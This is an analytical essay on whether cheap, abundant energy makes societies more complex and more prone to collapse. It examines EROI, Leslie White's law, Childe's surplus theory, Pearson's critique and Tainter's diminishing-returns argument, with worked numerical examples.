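# Does cheap, abundant energy make societies more complex and more likely to collapse?

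## The claim and its terms

Every society runs on the energy its people can get, from sources such as grain, firewood, coal or electricity. An old idea in anthropology is that a society with energy to spare becomes more complex, meaning that it supports more specialists, officials, institutions and rules. Leslie White turned this idea into a law of cultural evolution in the mid-twentieth century. Some writers also argue that complexity built on cheap energy can grow beyond what the society can manage or sustain, which makes collapse more likely.

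A cheap new source of energy is a danger as well as a benefit if both steps hold, but it may be what keeps a complex society going if they fail. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which set many of the terms of the later debate, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that industrial societies would need a new energy source to avoid falling living standards and an eventual global collapse.

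### Surplus energy and energy gain

It takes energy to get energy. Farmers must eat before they can plough, and oil companies burn diesel to drill. Tainter, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain*, describe energy gain as the difference between the energy obtained and the energy spent to obtain it. They also equate it with the energy return on investment (EROI), which is the first amount divided by the second. The same difference can come with very different ratios. Spending 1 unit to get 11 and spending 100 to get 110 both yield a net 10 units, but the ratio is 11 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, and only the ratio shows how much easier the first is. The ratio is the usual measure.

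EROI also gives the share of energy left over. A society that obtains E units uses E/EROI units to get them, so it keeps E − E/EROI, which is a fraction 1 − 1/EROI of the total.

| Energy gain (EROI) | Share left for everything else | Gross energy needed to deliver 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | 0% | no amount is enough |

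Halving the energy gain from 20 to 10 reduces the share of energy left after energy production by only five percentage points, while halving it from 4 to 2 reduces that share by twenty-five. Energy analysts call the steep part of the curve the "net energy cliff", and *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) puts its edge at a gain of roughly 10 to 15. Losing half its energy gain could therefore have little effect on a society that starts with a high gain but seriously harm one that starts with a low gain.

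Net energy is what remains after this deduction. Some of it must go to basic needs such as food and warmth. The rest is surplus energy, which can support potters, priests, tax collectors and physicists.

Abundant energy need not be cheap. The ecologist Charles Hall told Scientific American that plenty of oil remains in the ground, but much less of it has a high EROI. A source with a low return can still supply a lot of energy if there is enough of it. As Tainter and colleagues point out, each peasant household yields little tax, and collecting it is expensive, but an agrarian empire has a great many households. For example, a society that draws 1,000 units of energy at a gain of 2 spends 500 units getting it and has 500 left to use, while one that draws 400 units at a gain of 20 spends 20 and has 380 left.

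The total also doesn't show how much energy there is per person. If the first society has 1,000 members and the second has 100, the second nets more than seven times as much per person. Lambert, Hall and colleagues, in *Energy, EROI and quality of life*, treat energy use per person and EROI as separate measures. They found that living standards rise with both, up to about 150 gigajoules per person or an EROI of 20, with no further improvement above those levels. This finding is about welfare, though, and a society's complexity may not rise or fall with its welfare.

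Published EROI figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Suppose an oil field lifts 20 units of oil, burns 5 on site and needs 1 unit from outside as steel and machinery. An analyst who treats the 5 units as a production loss gets an EROI of 15 (15 delivered, 1 invested). One who treats them as an investment gets 3.3 (20 produced, 6 invested). The rest of society gains 14 units either way, but the two figures fall on opposite sides of the cliff. Norway and Cavalié favour the higher figure, arguing that EROI should measure what an energy system contributes to society, not how efficiently it runs.

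The boundary of the system matters as much. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) gives a typical EROI of 15 to 25 for solar panels in Central Europe, counting the installation alone. Beck then models a supply that is 80% wind and 20% solar. Its EROI is 10.7 to 16.0 without storage or backup, 3.4 to 7.7 with seasonal hydrogen storage, and 0.7 to 2.3 with 24 hours of batteries. An EROI below 1 is a net energy loss. These figures are benchmarks, not forecasts for a real grid. Even so, a solar panel can count as cheap energy when a reliable supply built from solar and wind does not. Beck cites earlier work that puts the minimum EROI for a modern industrial society at about 7 to 10, but Norway and Cavalié regard estimates of the minimum for a prosperous society as speculative.

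### Social complexity

In his 1988 book, Tainter treats complexity as a combination of a society's size, the number of its parts and how much they differ, the number of specialised roles its people fill, and the means it has of holding these together. He cites estimates of a few dozen distinct social roles or "personalities" among hunter-gatherers and more than a million in industrial societies. Modern European censuses alone list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

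Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, defines complexity as differentiation in structure and behaviour, together with the degree of organisation or constraint, and no longer includes size. This narrower definition suits the question better. More food usually means more people, so if size counts as complexity, cheap energy raises complexity almost by definition, leaving little to test. A thousand farming villages that all do the same things and have no shared authority form a simple society despite their large population. Bringing them under one tax office, one court and one army raises complexity without changing the population.

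Wealth is also a poor guide to complexity. Around AD 300 the Roman government became larger, more complex and more organised, after half a century of war and insolvency that had nearly ended the empire.

Even under the narrower definition, complexity covers a lot. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* remarks that Tainter uses the word "pretty loosely", applying it to farming, fuel extraction, research and education as well as politics. The criticism has some merit, because falling returns on medical research are weak evidence about returns on bureaucracy. In practice, researchers use indicators of complexity. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists social stratification, specialised occupations, central control, monumental building, flows of information, trade and the size of the territory under one government. These can rise and fall at different times.

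### Collapse

Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so he classes the short-lived Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls slower losses weakness or decline.

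Several familiar disasters do not count as collapse in this sense. The potato blight that struck Ireland in 1845 killed or drove abroad a large part of the population, but Irish political organisation did not break down. Conquest usually does not count either. Tainter holds that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, because a strong neighbour would otherwise annex the failing state and go on administering its people. He explains the long shrinkage of the Byzantine and Ottoman empires this way. A new dynasty that keeps the old offices running also counts only as a change of regime. The loss of an overseas empire is a borderline case. Tainter allows that the Spanish, French and British empires could join his list of collapses, but notes that they differ from most of the others on it because the government at home survived.

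Under the power-vacuum condition, if two societies decay equally far from the same internal causes, only the one without strong neighbours will be counted as a collapse.

The time limit is also open to dispute. A table in *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay on what it calls catabolic collapse, lists the collapse of the Western Roman Empire as taking 310 years, that of the lowland Maya about 150 and that of medieval Mesopotamia about 550. On this account, Rome fell in steps, with a period of stability at a lower level after each crisis. If "a few decades" is read strictly, Rome then either collapsed several times or only declined, although it is one of Tainter's three main cases.

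### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Cheap energy raises social complexity.
2. Complexity has running costs, and its returns diminish, so that each further unit spent on it brings less benefit than the one before.
3. Complexity can outgrow a society's capacity to manage it, that is, to understand, coordinate and repair what it has built.
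4. A society in that condition is likelier to collapse.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. Without the first, complexity may still bring societies down, but cheap energy is not the cause. The first premise also has the most determined opponents. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, holds that complexity most often grows to solve problems and then compels a society to use more resources. Tainter also argues that people tend to avoid complexity because it takes work, and he calls it naive to suppose that they will build it whenever they have energy to spare. Roman similarly holds that shortage first makes a society more complex, since administrations, divisions of labour and inventions often develop to deal with it.

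Without the second premise, complexity would take no resources to maintain and would always bring further benefits, so a society could keep adding to it indefinitely without risk. Without the third, a society's administrators and engineers would always keep up with the systems they had to run, so the society would be sound, though it might need a lot of resources.

The fourth premise is distinct from the third, as Tainter's account of Byzantine history shows. Plague killed a quarter to a third of the population from 541, and in the following century Arab armies took the richest provinces. The government could no longer pay for the state it had. It halved military pay twice, then gave soldiers land in place of most of their wages, and it merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. Literature and city life shrank, but the empire survived, and after 840 it nearly doubled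 in size. Tainter calls this simplification, a deliberate cut in complexity and its costs, and considers such cases very rare. Because they are rare, premise 4 still holds as a statement about likelihood, though not as a law.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that cheap energy makes collapse more likely overall. Cheap energy may add to complexity, but it also meets the upkeep needs described in premise 2 and provides reserves against bad years. Collapse becomes more likely overall only if the added burden outweighs the added means of carrying it.

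### Three versions of the claim

Writers link cheap energy to collapse in different ways. In the boldest version, abundance itself is the cause, and a society collapses while its energy is still cheap because it has become too complex for anyone to coordinate. Anthropologists have proposed another direct route from abundance to collapse, which Tainter reviews. Harner suggested in 1970 that hierarchy exists to cope with scarcity, so rich new resources remove the need for it. Jelinek described villagers along the Pecos River in New Mexico who gave up settled farming for mobile bison hunting when wetter conditions spread the grasslands between 1250 and 1350. On this view, abundance lowers complexity, the reverse of premise 1. Tainter thinks the idea applies mainly to simpler societies and cannot explain the fall of Rome.

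A more cautious version of the claim is that the danger comes when energy becomes harder to obtain. While energy is easy to obtain, a society takes on commitments that it cannot easily shed later, such as cities, armies and irrigation works. Suppose it draws 100 units a year at a gain of 20, so that it uses 5 units to obtain them and nets 95, of which 85 are committed. If the gain falls to 5, it uses 20 units and nets 80, which is 5 short of its commitments. To meet them, it would have to raise gross output to about 106. *EROI of different fuels and the implications for society* (Hall, Lambert and Balogh, 2014) describes the same problem in a modern economy, where a falling EROI diverts a growing share of output to obtaining energy. Mesopotamia offers an earlier parallel. Irrigation there at first produced wealth that helped cities and empires to form. Its later expansion, under the Third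 Dynasty of Ur (2100–2000 BC) and again under the Abbasid Caliphate (AD 750–1258), lowered the gain so far that average yields per hectare fell, and according to Tainter and colleagues, both political systems collapsed.

In the mildest version of the claim, cheap energy does no harm and only postpones a collapse that has other causes. Tainter argued in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996) that problem-solving systems need more resources over time, and that they collapse without increasing energy subsidies. He had written in 1988 that new energy might not reverse the diminishing returns but would make them easier to finance. *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter 1995) therefore counts further energy development as part of the remedy.

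Timing is the easiest evidence to look for. If abundance directly causes collapse, some societies should collapse while their energy gain is high or rising, so finding that nearly every collapse follows a fall in gain would be evidence against the direct version. A society whose energy gain stayed high for centuries would be a better test, because under the commitments version it should be safe from collapse for as long as the supply lasts.

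The commitments and postponement versions are harder to tell apart because both predict trouble when energy becomes expensive. They differ on whether the society would have been safer without the cheap energy. The order of events helps somewhat to distinguish them. A burst of new institutions after a windfall, with no war or shortage to prompt it, favours the commitments version, whereas postponement is more likely if a society builds institutions under pressure and then finds the energy to run them. Comparing similar societies under similar pressures, some with a windfall and some without, would help more. The Mesopotamian record of falling yields and failing states counts against the direct version in those two cases but fits either of the others.

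## Surplus energy as the cause of complexity

The first premise, that cheap energy makes societies more complex, has a long history. Eighteenth-century writers such as Turgot and Adam Smith ranked societies by how they fed themselves, from hunting through herding and farming to commerce. *The Surplus Approach, the Polanyian Tradition, and Institutions in Economic Anthropology* (Cesaratto and Di Bucchianico, 2021) traces the idea from these writers to modern archaeology. In the twentieth century, Leslie White restated it in terms of energy, and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe in terms of food.

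### White's law

White, an American anthropologist, published his law of cultural evolution in 1943. As *Historical trends in global energy consumption* summarises it, cultural development varies, other things being equal, with the energy people harness per head per year, the efficiency with which they turn it into useful work, or both. White later wrote this as E × T → C, where E is that annual energy per person, T is the efficiency of the tools that put it to work, and C is the degree of cultural development.

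Suppose each person in a society harnesses 10 units of energy, and their tools turn a tenth of it into useful work, giving 1 unit of work per person. Doubling either the energy or the efficiency gives 2 units, and doubling both gives 4. Efficiency cannot rise above 100%, but the supply of energy has no such limit. White also thought that having more energy leads people to improve their tools. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) quotes him calling energy the "primary and basic" factor.

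The introduction of the stirrup to Europe is a possible case of T changing while E stays the same. According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article, riders had used horses for centuries, but stirrups let them put much more force behind a lance. Mounted warfare then became too expensive for peasants, and a class of landed knights developed around it. Historians have disputed this explanation of feudalism, but it illustrates how, under White's law, a society can change without a new source of energy.

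White held that technology shapes social organisation, which shapes ideas, and that people do not consciously direct this process. He did not think more evolved cultures were better. In 1955, the sociologist Fred Cottrell made the weaker claim that available energy limits what people can do and influences what they will do.

White's E counts all the energy a society harnesses, including what goes back into obtaining more. This limits E as a measure here, because two societies with the same E can have very different amounts left to use if their energy gains differ. T does not correct for this, because it measures how well people use energy, not how much energy they need to obtain it. White's law is therefore about abundant energy, and it applies to cheap energy only where the two go together.

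The other weakness is that E is energy per person. White credited the advances of the Neolithic, the period when farming and herding began, to a rise in this figure. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins recalled objecting that energy per person was the same as in the Old Stone Age, because the human body was still the main source of mechanical power. CB (2026), a blogger who quotes this recollection, suggests that White's formula would have some validity if it used total energy instead. But total energy rises with population, so using it would again confuse size with complexity.

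### From the harvest to the state

Childe divided early history into two revolutions. In the Neolithic Revolution, people took up farming and herding, which allowed a community to produce more food than it ate. They could store grain from one year to the next. The Urban Revolution followed in the Near East, in river basins and oases where a central power had to coordinate irrigation works.

Cesaratto and Di Bucchianico describe how Childe thought the surplus led to the state. Surplus food supported craftsmen, merchants, transport workers, officials, clerks, soldiers and priests. Bronze tools, for example, required miners, smelters and smiths who did not grow their own food, and because the mines were often far away, communities that wanted bronze also needed trade. Granaries adjoined the temples, and the priests and officials took a major share of what came in. Running the stores and the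 irrigation required writing, arithmetic and a calendar. Formal laws replaced unwritten custom, and a state emerged to enforce them and carry out public works. White's *Evolution of Culture* (2007, first published in 1959) follows a similar path from the agricultural revolution to the union of state and church.

Economists in the tradition of Smith and Marx write the surplus as S = P − N, where P is output after replacing seed and other means of production, and N is what the producers need to consume. A village of 100 farmers would have no surplus if it harvested 1,200 sacks of grain a year, kept 200 as seed and ate 10 sacks per person. If the harvest doubled to 2,400 sacks with the same fields, seed and labour, P would be 2,200 and N would still be 1,000. The surplus would be 1,200 sacks, enough to feed 120 people who don't farm.

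Childe's account works only if some of those 120 people become smiths, clerks and priests, and the archaeological record suggests this can take a very long time. Darmangeat (2020), in *Surplus, storage and the emergence of wealth*, notes that several thousand years passed between the first farming and the first ruling classes. Childe noticed the delay but did not clearly explain it.

Farming was not always necessary either. Peoples on the Northwest Coast of North America lived by hunting, gathering and fishing, stored food, and had marked differences in wealth. Yet Darmangeat notes that none of them had a formal political structure, while the much more equal Iroquois had elections, councils and set procedures. In Childe's chain, wealth and government grow out of the same surplus, but in both these cases one developed without much of the other.

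### Competition between societies

Childe's argument would be stronger if it explained why societies must use their surplus. Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical biology, had proposed an explanation for living things in 1922. He argued that as long as some available energy goes unused, natural selection favours organisms that capture more of it and use it in ways that help their kind survive. The total flow of energy through living things therefore tends to rise. The ecologist Howard Odum extended the idea to ecosystems and human societies as the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that prevail are those that take in the most energy and use it effectively.

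Power here means useful energy per unit of time. In 1955 Odum and Richard Pinkerton argued that getting the most power usually means giving up some efficiency, because very efficient processes tend to run slowly. In their simplest case, energy intake falls in a straight line as efficiency e rises, so useful power is proportional to e(1 − e), which is greatest when e is one half. White's product has no such trade-off, because energy and efficiency are separate factors that can both keep rising.

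Odum also cared about where the energy goes. *Culture and Energy Usage* gives his example of American hunters, whose licence fees pay a government department to maintain the animals they hunt. The department allows more hunting when the herds grow too large and less when they shrink. Odum considered this kind of feedback useful work, unlike a society's destructive discharge of energy.

The principle explains why the villagers would face pressure to use their surplus. Suppose they respond to the doubled harvest by working less, while a neighbouring village uses its own doubled harvest to feed 120 soldiers and smiths. The neighbours can then take the villagers' fields. After many such contests, most surviving societies would be ones that used their surplus, even if their people would have preferred to rest.

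This argument applies only where rivals are close enough to compete, so an isolated village could rest for centuries. The winners also need not be more complex. They might win because they used their grain to raise more children, and so had more farmers to send into battle. The principle also becomes circular if the only evidence that a society used its energy effectively is that it survived.

Richard Adams, an anthropologist who built on White's work, applied the prediction only to humanity as a whole. He thought humanity would inevitably harness more energy as long as there was more to harness, but that this did not determine the course of any particular society. This position is easier to defend, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining why one society became complex and another did not. It also leaves open how far energy causes complexity and how far it only makes it possible.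 A village may need grain to feed an army but raise one because its neighbours' army is a threat, which is close to Tainter's view that complexity grows to solve problems.

### Whether a surplus exists before anyone claims it

The economist Harry Pearson (1957) thought the whole approach rested on a confusion. In *The Economy has no Surplus*, he observed that a surplus is whatever a society has beyond its subsistence needs, so the idea is only as clear as the definition of those needs.

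If subsistence means the food people need to stay alive, then everything above that level is what Pearson called an absolute surplus, free for any use. Pearson objected that no one has ever found a whole society living at this minimum, and that even the poorest peoples dance, sing and fight wars. The minimum is also hard to determine. The population of India and Pakistan grew from 306 million in 1921 to about 438 million in 1951 on a poor diet, and experts could not say how many more people the land could feed.

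Subsistence might instead mean whatever a society considers necessary. A priest's keep or a harvest feast is then as much a need as bread, and there is no surplus until the society sets something aside for a purpose. Pearson called this a relative surplus and argued that a society can create one without producing more, by moving goods from one use to another. He cited the biblical story of Joseph storing grain in Egypt, but the example is awkward because Joseph stored it during seven years of unusually good harvests. Classical Athens is a better example, because wealthy Athenians had to pay for the upkeep and crews of warships, the training of performers for religious festivals, and grain imports for other citizens. They did so for prestige as well as out of public duty.

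Pearson also accused his opponents of circular reasoning. If researchers take the existence of chiefs or trade as proof that a society had a surplus, they cannot then use the surplus to explain the chiefs or the trade. Pearson rejected even the moderate view that a surplus is necessary for complexity but not sufficient. He wrote that "there are always and everywhere potential surpluses available" and that the institutions for turning them into actual surpluses are what count.

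The anthropologist Marvin Harris replied in 1959. He agreed that people everywhere do more than stay alive, but thought laboratory studies could establish fairly precise minimum needs for individuals and groups, according to the summaries in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1959*. Cesaratto and Di Bucchianico quote him as writing that few anthropologists would think stratified and specialised societies could grow without at least some surplus food. But he saw no reason to expect the degree of stratification to match the size of the surplus, and wanted to revise the theory rather than abandon it.

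George Dalton, an economic anthropologist who sided with Pearson, answered in 1960 that subsistence includes religion and whatever else a society needs to survive as a society. On this view, priests supply a necessity, so they do not live off a surplus.

Harris was right that there is a physical limit. Before its harvest doubled, the village had 1,000 sacks to eat, and no institution could have made them feed 100 farmers and another 120 people at 10 sacks each. But the village might have supported a few people who didn't farm. Darmangeat argues that even a poor society of hunter-gatherers could support some people who produce nothing, because supporting them might shrink its population instead of ruining it. With fewer people living off the same territory, each worker would bring in more. A small surplus therefore limits how many officials and specialists a society can have, but doesn't rule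 them out.

Pearson has the stronger case on whether surplus is enough to cause complexity. Even Cesaratto and Di Bucchianico, who defend the idea of surplus against him, accept that a surplus emerges through political as well as technical change, probably led by a rising elite that gains control of resources.

Pearson's objection applies less to the energy version of the claim than to Childe's. Analysts can measure net energy without deciding what people need, and they have to decide that only when they calculate how much of that energy is surplus.

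### What people do with spare capacity

One explanation that Pearson criticised came from the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who argued that in southern Africa the Khoikhoi had more specialised rulers than the San, whom he called Bushmen, because the San produced no surplus. Richard Lee later studied the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari, and found that adults worked only about two and a half days a week to get their food, so they evidently had time to produce more if they had wanted to.

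Lee recorded his figure over four weeks in 1964, and it does not include cooking, collecting firewood or making tools, so the !Kung had less free time than it suggests. Hunter-gatherers who often move camp also have little use for stored food, which they would have to carry. The Kuikuru of the Brazilian Amazon are a better test because they are settled farmers. Robert Carneiro reported that Kuikuru men spent about two hours a day on their gardens and another hour and a half fishing.

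In *Stone Age Economics*, Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". Textbooks ranked hunters last in energy per person per year and usually inferred that they had to work continuously just to survive, which Sahlins disputed. If he is right, low energy use can reflect modest wants as well as a lack of means.

New technology can save people time without leading them to produce a surplus. Darmangeat cites a report that the Yir Yoront of Australia spent the time they saved with steel axes on sleep. He also cites Marx's example of people in New Guinea who could meet their needs from wild sago palms by working twelve hours a week. Marx concluded that they would produce a surplus only if someone forced them to work longer.

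Some of this idleness may be a form of insurance. *Culture and Energy Usage* argues that any society must keep most of its members below full capacity most of the time to cope with emergencies. A village that worked at full capacity in ordinary years would have no spare labor when a flood or an attack came. If this is right, counting all idle hours as surplus overstates how much time a society could devote to complexity.

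People who do use extra energy use it in different ways. The same article compares three African farming peoples who increased their available energy by acquiring slaves. The Bemba mainly traded them, the Tonga put them to work around the homestead, and the Chokwe used them as porters and for trade.

A further difficulty for Childe is that the first farmers may not have had cheap energy. Darmangeat finds that cultivators generally worked more than foragers, and that health seems to have worsened with agriculture. Farming produced far more food per hectare, but populations grew until each worker was little better off than before. He suggests that population density mattered more than productivity. Taking food from scattered nomads would have required great effort from a ruler, whereas settled farmers living close together were much easier to supervise. Energy still matters in this explanation,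 but per unit of land rather than per person or per hour of work.

### The village with twice the harvest

The village with its 1,200 extra sacks could respond in at least seven ways.

| Response | What happens to the extra grain | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Work about half as much | Nobody grows it | None |
| Eat better | The villagers consume it | None |
| Raise more children | It feeds up to 120 more people, who also farm | A larger village of the same kind |
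| Save for bad years | It goes into storage | None if each household keeps its own; some if a common granary needs a keeper |
| Hold feasts and give gifts | Guests and allies receive it | Some, if the givers gain lasting authority |
| Support specialists | It feeds up to 120 smiths, priests or soldiers | A clear increase |
| Pay tribute to a lord | It feeds the lord's household and officials | A clear increase |

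Only the last two responses reliably make the society more complex. All seven start from the same surplus, so its size cannot explain which one the villagers choose. Their choice depends on things like hostile neighbours, a custom of competitive feasting, or a lord strong enough to collect tribute. The crop matters too, because economists have linked early states more closely to cereals, which are easy to store and tax, than to productive land in general.

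A surplus therefore makes complexity possible but does not produce it. Premise 1 may still hold as a tendency across many societies. If harvests improve and a few villages use the extra grain to support soldiers and officials, then absorb the villages that do not, the region becomes more complex even though most villages would have chosen to rest.

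## Problem solving as the cause of complexity

White and Childe started from spare energy, but Tainter starts from problems such as invasion, drought or crowding and works out what resources it takes to deal with them. In 2022 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that the idea came to him in 1983 while he was reading ecologists' work on the benefits and drawbacks of different ways for animals to forage.

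### From a problem to a more complex society

In his 1988 book, Tainter treats societies as organisations for solving problems. When people face a threat or a shortage, they add offices, specialists, rules or machines. Feeding, training and coordinating the people involved takes labour, money, time and ultimately energy, so the society needs more resources per head. People also try the solutions that need the fewest resources first. Later problems therefore take more resources to solve, which is why returns diminish.

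In 2006, Tainter cited A. V. Chayanov's study of 25 farming families in Volokolamsk, in pre-revolutionary Russia, as evidence that people avoid extra work. The more workers a household had for its size, the less each of them worked, so the families that could have produced the most fell furthest below their capacity. This supports Tainter's view that people don't expand production just because they can. It is weaker evidence that they dislike complexity, because people can choose to do less farm work without avoiding institutions such as courts or markets.

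Tainter thinks complexity grew anyway because it usually solves problems. People can add an office or a rule quickly, building on what they already have. Each addition also looks manageable at the time, and in the 2022 interview Tainter blamed the damage on the accumulated burden.

Suppose a society has 60 units of energy to spare each year, and five problems arise one after another. Each drains 10 units a year if ignored and takes 6 units a year to solve. Solving all five leaves 30 units, while ignoring them all would leave 10. Every decision to solve a problem was correct, yet the society has half as much to spare as when it started. Returns haven't diminished, because each solution takes 6 units and saves 10. If the five solutions instead take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 units as the easy ones run out, only 20 units remain, and the last solution takes as much energy as it saves. The accumulating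 energy use of solutions and diminishing returns are therefore separate mechanisms, and the first could put a society in trouble without the second.

### The curve of benefit and complexity

Tainter's theory concerns the marginal return, which is the output added by the latest unit of input, rather than the average return, which is total output divided by total input. For example, suppose C units of complexity bring a total benefit of 12C − C², and each unit costs 4.

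| Units of complexity | Total benefit | Added by the last unit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 32 | −3 | 32 | 0 |

Up to 4 units, each addition yields more benefit than it uses in resources. From 4 to 6 units, the total benefit still rises, but by less than the resources the additions use. Past 6 units, the total benefit falls, and at 8 units the society gets the same total benefit as at 4 but uses twice the resources.

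Tainter's own curve has a similar hump. Complexity brings large benefits early on. As the curve flattens, taxes rise and reserves shrink, so that a shock the society could once have absorbed becomes dangerous. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Tainter describes a society at this stage searching for alternatives, as new ideologies spread and both peasants and wealthy merchants resist the state's demands or try to break away. Once the curve falls, people could have the same benefits from a much simpler society that takes far fewer resources to maintain, and collapse can become an economical choice for many of them.

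In the table, the marginal return falls from 11 for the first unit to 5 for the fourth, yet 4 units is still the best level. Diminishing returns are normal in any sensible investment. Evidence of falling returns does not show that a society is in danger unless it also shows that the latest additions take more than they bring.

The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten asks why a state doesn't grow to the best point and stop. Tainter answers that problems keep coming. Foragers can scatter when food runs short, but a dense farming population usually cannot, so it has to invest in more organisation. The reviewer finds this answer weak and suggests that some complexity is hard to reverse. A state can give up a territory, but when taxpayers find loopholes and officials close them, both sides' methods only become more elaborate. People also come to expect the benefits the state has given them.

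Tainter's account of European warfare offers a better answer: no state could stop at the level of military spending that suited it best, because the value of its army depended on the strength of its neighbors' armies. When cannon made castles obsolete in the fifteenth century, states built low, thick fortifications with angled bastions. Siena spent so much on these defenses against Florence that it could not afford an army, and it lost its independence. Several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and the cost of fielding a soldier rose by 500% in the decades before 1630. Yet land warfare remained largely a stalemate, since rivals could buy the same weapons and mercenaries.

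### Farms and dairies

Tainter's best evidence for diminishing returns comes from farming. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to work their land harder. At first, farmers clear forest plots and leave them fallow for up to 25 years between periods of cultivation. They then shorten the fallow until they grow one crop a year, and later several. Output per hectare rises, but output per hour of work falls.

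Figures from northern Greece fit this pattern. Labour there is about 15 times more productive at 200 hours per hectare a year than at 2,000. The comparison must be of marginal hours, as the caption in Tainter's 1988 book indicates. If it were of averages, a farmer who worked ten times as long would harvest a third less, but Tainter says such a farmer harvests more.

The Greek figures are good evidence about adding labour to a fixed area of land, but they provide little evidence about a society that can clear new land, import food or change its crops. More labour is also not the same as more complexity. Some of the extra hours may go into new tasks such as irrigation and manuring, but others may go into more digging.

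American dairying between 1850 and 1910 fits Tainter's argument more closely, because the work itself became more elaborate. Farmers began to milk through the winter, fed their cows better and met stricter rules on sanitation. Milk yield per cow rose by about 50%, from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds a year, but labour per cow rose by more, from 77 to 141 hours, so output per hour fell by 17.5%. The marginal return fell further. The extra 1,199 pounds took an extra 64 hours, or about 19 pounds per hour, compared with 31 at the start.

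But measuring output in pounds of milk misses much of what the extra work was for. Clean milk is worth more than dirty milk, and milk in January may be worth more than additional milk in June. The series also covers a period without a major technical breakthrough, so it shows the effects of using a method more intensively but can't show how an industry changes over the long run.

### Schools, laboratories, hospitals and offices

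Tainter cites figures on education that S. G. Strumilin collected in the Soviet Union in 1924. The first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5% a year, the third year by a further 8%, and the fourth to sixth by only 4–5% a year. These figures measure the marginal returns for individual workers in the economy of the time, but not what a society gains when a few people study long enough to design its power stations.

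Tainter's American figures, from the economist Fritz Machlup, mostly measure cost. In 1957–58, a year of college cost the country nearly eleven times as much per student as a year of home education for a child under six. The cost of home education was mainly income that parents gave up. To show that benefits did not rise as fast as costs, Tainter argues that general learning must be worth more than specialised learning because all later learning depends on it. This doesn't follow, because part of the value of learning to read is that it lets someone study medicine later, and the value of learning to read does not determine how much another year of medical school adds.

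Patents per scientist and engineer fell in the United States throughout the first half of the twentieth century. Excluding government-financed projects, the number of industrial researchers grew 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, while corporate patents rose by only 23% from the late 1930s to the late 1950s. Machlup warned that a decline in inventing was not the only possible explanation. Fewer inventions might be patentable, or firms might seek fewer patents, and he attributed most of the fall to military research, which seldom produces patents. Tainter replied that the decline began well before the Second World War, and that inventions per scientist also fell in nearly all of 50 countries between the late 1960s and late 1970s, including many that did little military research. This makes a real fall in patents per researcher likely. But patent counts give the transistor the same weight as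 a better bottle cap, so they cannot show that the value of research to society fell along with patents per researcher.

The health care series is the weakest. Tainter divides life expectancy by the percentage of national income spent on health. Americans lived 59.7 years on average in 1930, when the country spent 3.3% on health, and 74.5 years in 1982, when it spent 10.5%. The index therefore falls from 18.1 to 7.1, or by about 60%. However, this index measures the average return, and it includes all the years that people would have lived without medicine. Suppose people live 40 years with no health care, and each 1% of national income adds exactly five years. Spending 2% gives an index of 25 and spending 4% gives 15, a fall of 40% even though the marginal return is constant. Tainter's explanation, that medicine first conquered the diseases that were cheap to conquer, is still plausible.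 For example, the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000.

None of these series measures political complexity, which matters most for collapse. Tainter's closest evidence is C. Northcote Parkinson's figures on British officials. Between 1914 and 1967 the navy shrank from 542 capital ships to 114, while the number of Admiralty officials and clerks grew nearly eightfold. Parkinson blamed self-serving bureaucrats. Tainter disagreed, because private firms in several countries also employed more and more administrators per production worker. He attributed the growth to the work of coordinating complex organisations. But a firm that has to make a profit would not normally keep paying administrators who cost more than they bring in, so the private figures suggest that at least some of this added complexity was worth the cost.

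Tainter accepts that a reader could accuse him of picking examples that suit him. He answers that the examples illustrate a common problem, not a universal law, and that the problem is to be expected because people use the best options first. This reasoning is sound for a fixed list of options, but a society can also move people and money into new activities where returns are still high. Overall returns can therefore stay steady even if they fall in every established field.

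### The energy–complexity spiral

Tainter's later work gives surplus energy a larger role. In *Drilling Down*, a book about the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, he and Tadeusz Patzek describe an energy–complexity spiral. According to Our Finite World's summary, *Drilling Down Tainter and Patzek Tell the Energy Complexity Story* (2011), cheap and abundant energy allows a society to become more complex. This complexity helps it solve more problems but takes more energy to create. Obtaining that energy and using it to grow cause further problems, and the cycle repeats.

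This kind of spiral can level off. If one solution needs 10 more units of energy, and getting and using them causes problems whose solutions need 5 more, then 2.5 more, and so on, the total approaches 20 units. The total would grow without limit if each round needed at least as much energy as the one before. How much each round needs depends on the society and the energy source.

Abundant energy can start the spiral, and Tainter concedes that it sometimes has. In the talk *Human Resource Use*, Tainter (2009) agreed that energy sources of great potential had led to large expansions in population, wealth and complexity. He thought such occasions so rare that people name eras after them, as with the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. *Agriculture and the energy-complexity spiral* (Tainter, 2016) states that complexity can come either from abundant energy or from solving problems.

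This is a larger concession than the word "rare" suggests, because these two events, out of thousands, preceded much of the growth in complexity over the past 12,000 years. Tainter is probably right about how often a new institution follows a windfall, but the older view is much better at explaining how much of a modern society's complexity would exist without one.

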